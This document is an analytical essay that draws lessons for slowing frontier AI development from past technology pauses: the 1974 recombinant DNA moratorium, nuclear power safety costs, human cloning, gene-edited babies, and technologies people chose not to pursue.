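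The request was narrow, as Fredrickson (1991) explains in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. It covered experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. The eleven scientists asked colleagues only to think carefully before using other animal DNA. Much of the field could therefore continue.

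As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied with the moratorium, which the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes as the first voluntary one in the history of science. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the most powerful of the new methods, were among the signatories, so the people best placed to break the pause had publicly agreed to it. The heads of the leading AI labs did not sign the 2023 letter that asked them to pause.

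In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed by a large majority that "the pause is over", provided that researchers took precautions. A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted their recommendations as interim rules the next day. But *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reports that experiments resumed only after the NIH issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

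The pause therefore lasted seven months by one account and almost two years by the other. The accounts may differ because some experiments were delayed longer than others. Some work required sealed laboratories with airlocks and filtered air, which few universities had. Even Berg's ordinary laboratory had needed changes costing tens of thousands of dollars. The NIH didn't ease its rules substantially until January 1979, so some experiments may have been delayed more than four years. Even at seven months, the 1974 pause was about five times as long as Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, and it applied to the whole field rather than one company.

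#### Why the pause held

Researchers' concern started the pause, but the NIH's control of funding helped enforce the guidelines that followed. The NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support. Its legal power covered only its own staff and the people it funded. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research between 1976 and 1979 and passed none of them, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Few private laboratories did this work, and federal agencies pressed them to follow the same guidelines.

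The concern faded quickly. At Asilomar, James Watson, one of the eleven signatories, called for an end to the moratorium, and another scientist asked him what had changed in six months. Berg (2004) says in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. If early tests had confirmed the danger, the restrictions would probably have lasted much longer. The length of a pause depends on how worried researchers are at the start and what they learn during it.

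Scientists also used the time to make the work safer. They bred weakened strains of *E. coli*, and the guidelines for some experiments required a strain so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

It isn't clear that the pause delayed any medicine. Berg writes that useful products took longer than expected because genes were harder to manipulate than scientists had thought. The rules may have had more effect on which team succeeded first. Stephen Hall's *Invisible Frontiers* (1987) describes a race to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team that wanted to use the natural human gene needed a laboratory with the highest level of containment, so in 1978 it travelled to a military site in England, where contaminated samples ruined the experiment. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, built its gene from chemicals, which put it under much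 looser rules, and in September it announced that it had succeeded. The contamination might have happened anywhere, but the rules made the Harvard team's work much harder.

The seven-month pause may have prevented a longer delay, if Berg is right that the scientists' openness won public trust and helped them avoid a restrictive national law.

### Safety requirements and the cost of nuclear power

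Nuclear power is the standard example of safety costs holding back a technology. Korzekwa (2023) claims in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. But it is hard to separate the cost of safety requirements from the cost of other problems on the building sites.

In 2016, Jessica Lovering and colleagues published construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Among American reactors finished before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, those begun in 1972 cost nearly three times as much as those begun in 1967. Costs rose much more slowly in several other countries and fell in South Korea. The researchers concluded that nuclear power doesn't inevitably become more expensive.

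Their figures are "overnight" costs, which leave out the interest that builders pay during construction. In 2017, Jonathan Koomey and other critics objected that this hides much of the cost of delay. They also questioned the reliability of the Korean data. If a plant costs $5 billion before interest, spent evenly over construction, and the interest rate is 8 percent, the total is $6.1 billion if construction takes five years and $7.5 billion if it takes ten. A safety rule that only slowed construction from five years to ten would therefore add $1.4 billion without changing the overnight cost.

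In a 2020 paper, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues broke American nuclear plants down into their parts to find out why costs had increased. They found that more than half of the increase from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radioactive material inside after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of that. On recent projects, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

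These results make it unlikely that safety rules alone raised costs tenfold. But they don't show exactly how much of the increase came from safety rules, because a rule can also raise soft costs. If an inspector demands a design change halfway through construction, the builder may have to pay hundreds of people while they wait for new drawings. An accountant would record those wages as labour, even though a safety requirement caused them.

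#### Fewer plants, less learning

Safety costs can also slow a technology indirectly. Manufacturers usually get better at making something as they make more of it. Korzekwa writes that nuclear plants followed this pattern until about 1970, with costs falling by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of plants built, so the industry had fewer chances to learn how to lower costs.

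If each doubling cuts costs by 20 percent, an industry that misses three doublings pays about twice as much per plant as it otherwise would (1/0.8³ ≈ 1.95), plus the cost of the safety equipment. France kept building many reactors, and its costs rose more gradually than America's. That is consistent with this explanation, but it could also be due to France's standard designs.

Safety costs mainly delayed the wide use of nuclear power, not the first power station, since commercial reactors were already running when costs started to rise. Governments could enforce safety rules because nobody can legally run a reactor without a licence. The delay also had other causes. After the oil crisis of 1973, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made long projects expensive.

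### Human cloning and gene-edited babies

Scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Researchers in Shanghai cloned monkeys two decades later, so cloning a human is probably possible, but there is no confirmed case. Many countries prohibit human cloning, and scientists who tried it would risk their careers.

Human cloning is also dangerous for the child and has few customers. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. A clinic with a failure rate close to that would struggle to sell cloning even where it was legal. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the delay comes from ethical objections and how much from the danger and low demand.

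Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that later generations can inherit, is a better test because someone has done it. Chinese researchers reported the first edits to human embryos in April 2015, using embryos that couldn't develop into babies. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited to protect them from HIV. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

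Nearly everyone who could have edited an embryo for a pregnancy chose not to, yet the first such birth came within four years of the first experiments. This restraint has been much more effective at preventing wide use than at preventing the first use. The only publicly confirmed cases are the twins and a third child from He Jiankui's project. A 2020 survey of national policies by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited the practice and none explicitly allowed it.

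The commercial incentive to edit embryos has also been weak. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can have a healthy child by testing embryos and choosing one without it, which is safer than editing. The incentive may be growing. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, an American start-up, had raised $30 million to research embryo editing, with Sam Altman among its backers. Whether the restraint lasts once companies expect to profit from editing will be a better guide to AI than the first decade of restraint was.

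### Technologies that nobody pursued

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts disputes the common assumption that someone will build any technology that is possible and profitable. She lists about ten fields in which she thinks concern about safety or ethics has slowed valuable work, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and recreational drugs. In one of her examples, the American drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year.

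Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think, and that even minor obstacles can hold back something valuable for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace points out that countries with very different cultures have often become cautious about the same technologies without a treaty. She criticises the habit of dismissing delays because they are temporary.

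Grace's essay is a good argument against the idea that AI's arrival date is fixed. It doesn't show that AI labs will hold back, and she claims only that slowing AI is probably worth trying. In a comment on it, Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, objected that her ways of slowing AI differed greatly and that some weren't really about slowing it. Getting people to switch to safety research, for example, may do little to delay AI if a lab can hire replacements.

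#### Which cases count

AI Impacts has tried to make the argument more rigorous by studying individual cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for people who could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but gave it up because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. By October 2023 it had investigated three cases: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists 11 more that AI Impacts considers plausible but hasn't investigated, including human genetic engineering and, less convincingly, airships.

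A list of cases in which people held back shows that restraint is possible, but not how common it is. The list overstates restraint by leaving out the technologies that companies rushed, but it also misses some restraint, because people rarely notice a product that nobody made. A fair test would start with all the technologies that looked both valuable and dangerous in some year and count how often companies developed them at full speed anyway, but no one has done this.

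Korzekwa, who summarised the project's lessons, thinks the biggest reason for doubt is that it's unclear who would have profited. Geoengineering might save the world between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by limiting global warming, and cost perhaps a thousandth as much. But everyone would share the benefits, so a company that paid for it would have little to sell. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month earlier, but Pfizer and Moderna wouldn't necessarily have earned more. He can't tell whether the actual incentive was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

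AI companies can charge for each use of a model and keep the money, so they have a stronger incentive to proceed than most people in these cases had. Cases where people held back from something that would mostly have benefited others are therefore weak evidence that AI labs will slow down.

### Whether safety slows use more than invention

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and getting people to adopt them. They expect safety concerns to slow adoption more than the other two, especially in fields where mistakes can kill.

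Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of software from the American company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. After failures like that, a careful hospital wants evidence from its own patients, which takes time to collect. They also note that electricity took nearly 40 years to make factories much more productive, because owners had to reorganise the work around it.

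Nuclear power fits the argument well, since safety requirements limited how many reactors utilities built long after the technology was invented. Recombinant DNA fits less well, because scientists paused experiments years before there was a product, out of concern that the experiments themselves might be dangerous. Safety measures slow invention when the danger arises in the laboratory, as it did before OpenAI's training pauses in 2026.

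Another objection is that AI researchers use AI. A lab can give its staff a new model without waiting for a hospital or a regulator, and if the model writes bad code, an engineer can usually throw it away. By Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, adoption should be fast where mistakes have minor consequences, as they do in AI research. METR's guess that AI assistance explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that adoption there has already been fast.

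People outside the labs don't always wait for permission either. The AI Futures Project argued in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its 2025 reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, that many professionals had started using chatbots at work before their employers decided how to handle them.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that slow adoption eventually slows invention too. To improve a self-driving car or medical system, a company has to learn from real-world use, much as the nuclear industry learned by building plants. They are probably right about such systems. But in programming and mathematics, the skills that matter most for AI research, a lab can get feedback from automatic checks without having any customers.

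### How AI differs from these cases

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Nuclear power, 1970s | Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | years away | large, but hard for one company to capture | small | very large and already producing revenue |
| Who could do it | university laboratories in several countries | utilities and a few reactor makers | many genetics and fertility laboratories | a handful of companies |
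| How visible the work was | researchers shared results quickly | anyone could see the building sites | one team could hide it | data centres are visible, but training isn't |
| Who could stop it | the agencies that paid for it | licensing authorities | health authorities and courts | mostly the companies themselves |

The most important difference between AI and recombinant DNA is commercial value. Berg doubted in 2004 that another conference like Asilomar could settle newer disputes, partly because people now had money at stake. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* likewise argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals, such as the AI labs, rarely do. The difference is one of degree, since Stanford applied for a patent on the DNA method during the 1974 moratorium, but that moratorium didn't leave anyone with billions of dollars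 of idle equipment or shareholders waiting for the next product.

The small number of AI labs should make restraint easier. Suppose *N* groups are able to do something forbidden, and each has an independent chance *p* of doing it in any year. The average wait for the first breach is then

$$\frac{1}{1-(1-p)^N}\ \text{years}$$

| Groups able to do it | Yearly chance that each one does | Average wait for the first breach |
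|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.6 years |
| 5 | 1% | 20 years |
| 5 | 20% | 1.5 years |

When temptation is equally low, five groups hold out more than ten times as long as a hundred groups. But a high enough temptation removes this advantage. Real labs also watch each other, so the first breach would make further breaches more likely.

AI is also harder to monitor than nuclear power. Korzekwa notes that anyone building a reactor is soon easy to spot, while a data centre training a new model can look much like one updating a search engine. He adds that scientists had the most influence over geoengineering because they discouraged research early. When one prominent climate scientist broke this taboo in 2006, the number of papers on geoengineering grew more than 20-fold within two years. AI researchers can't easily create such a taboo now, because thousands of them have already built careers in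 the field.

In one respect, AI needs stronger restraint than nuclear power did. Two reactors are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so building half as many cuts a country's risk by about half. If a single very capable AI could cause a catastrophe, slowing its wide use reduces the risk much less, and what matters is when the first lab trains one. The example of gene editing suggests that this first training is harder to delay than wide use.

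Public control could change the comparison. Regulators get the blame when something they approved goes wrong but little credit when it goes well, so they tend to say no. Korzekwa considers this one reason they can block even very valuable products. The United States has no agency that must approve a frontier training run. AI labs also have no single funder like the NIH, which could insist on caution without losing money. Investors and chip suppliers could withhold money and chips, but they profit when the labs go faster.

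Governments have sometimes gained that kind of control suddenly. Italian voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, the year after Chernobyl, and Germany decided to close its plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011. People in both countries had known for decades that reactors could fail. A serious AI accident could likewise slow the labs more than years of warnings from their own researchers have.
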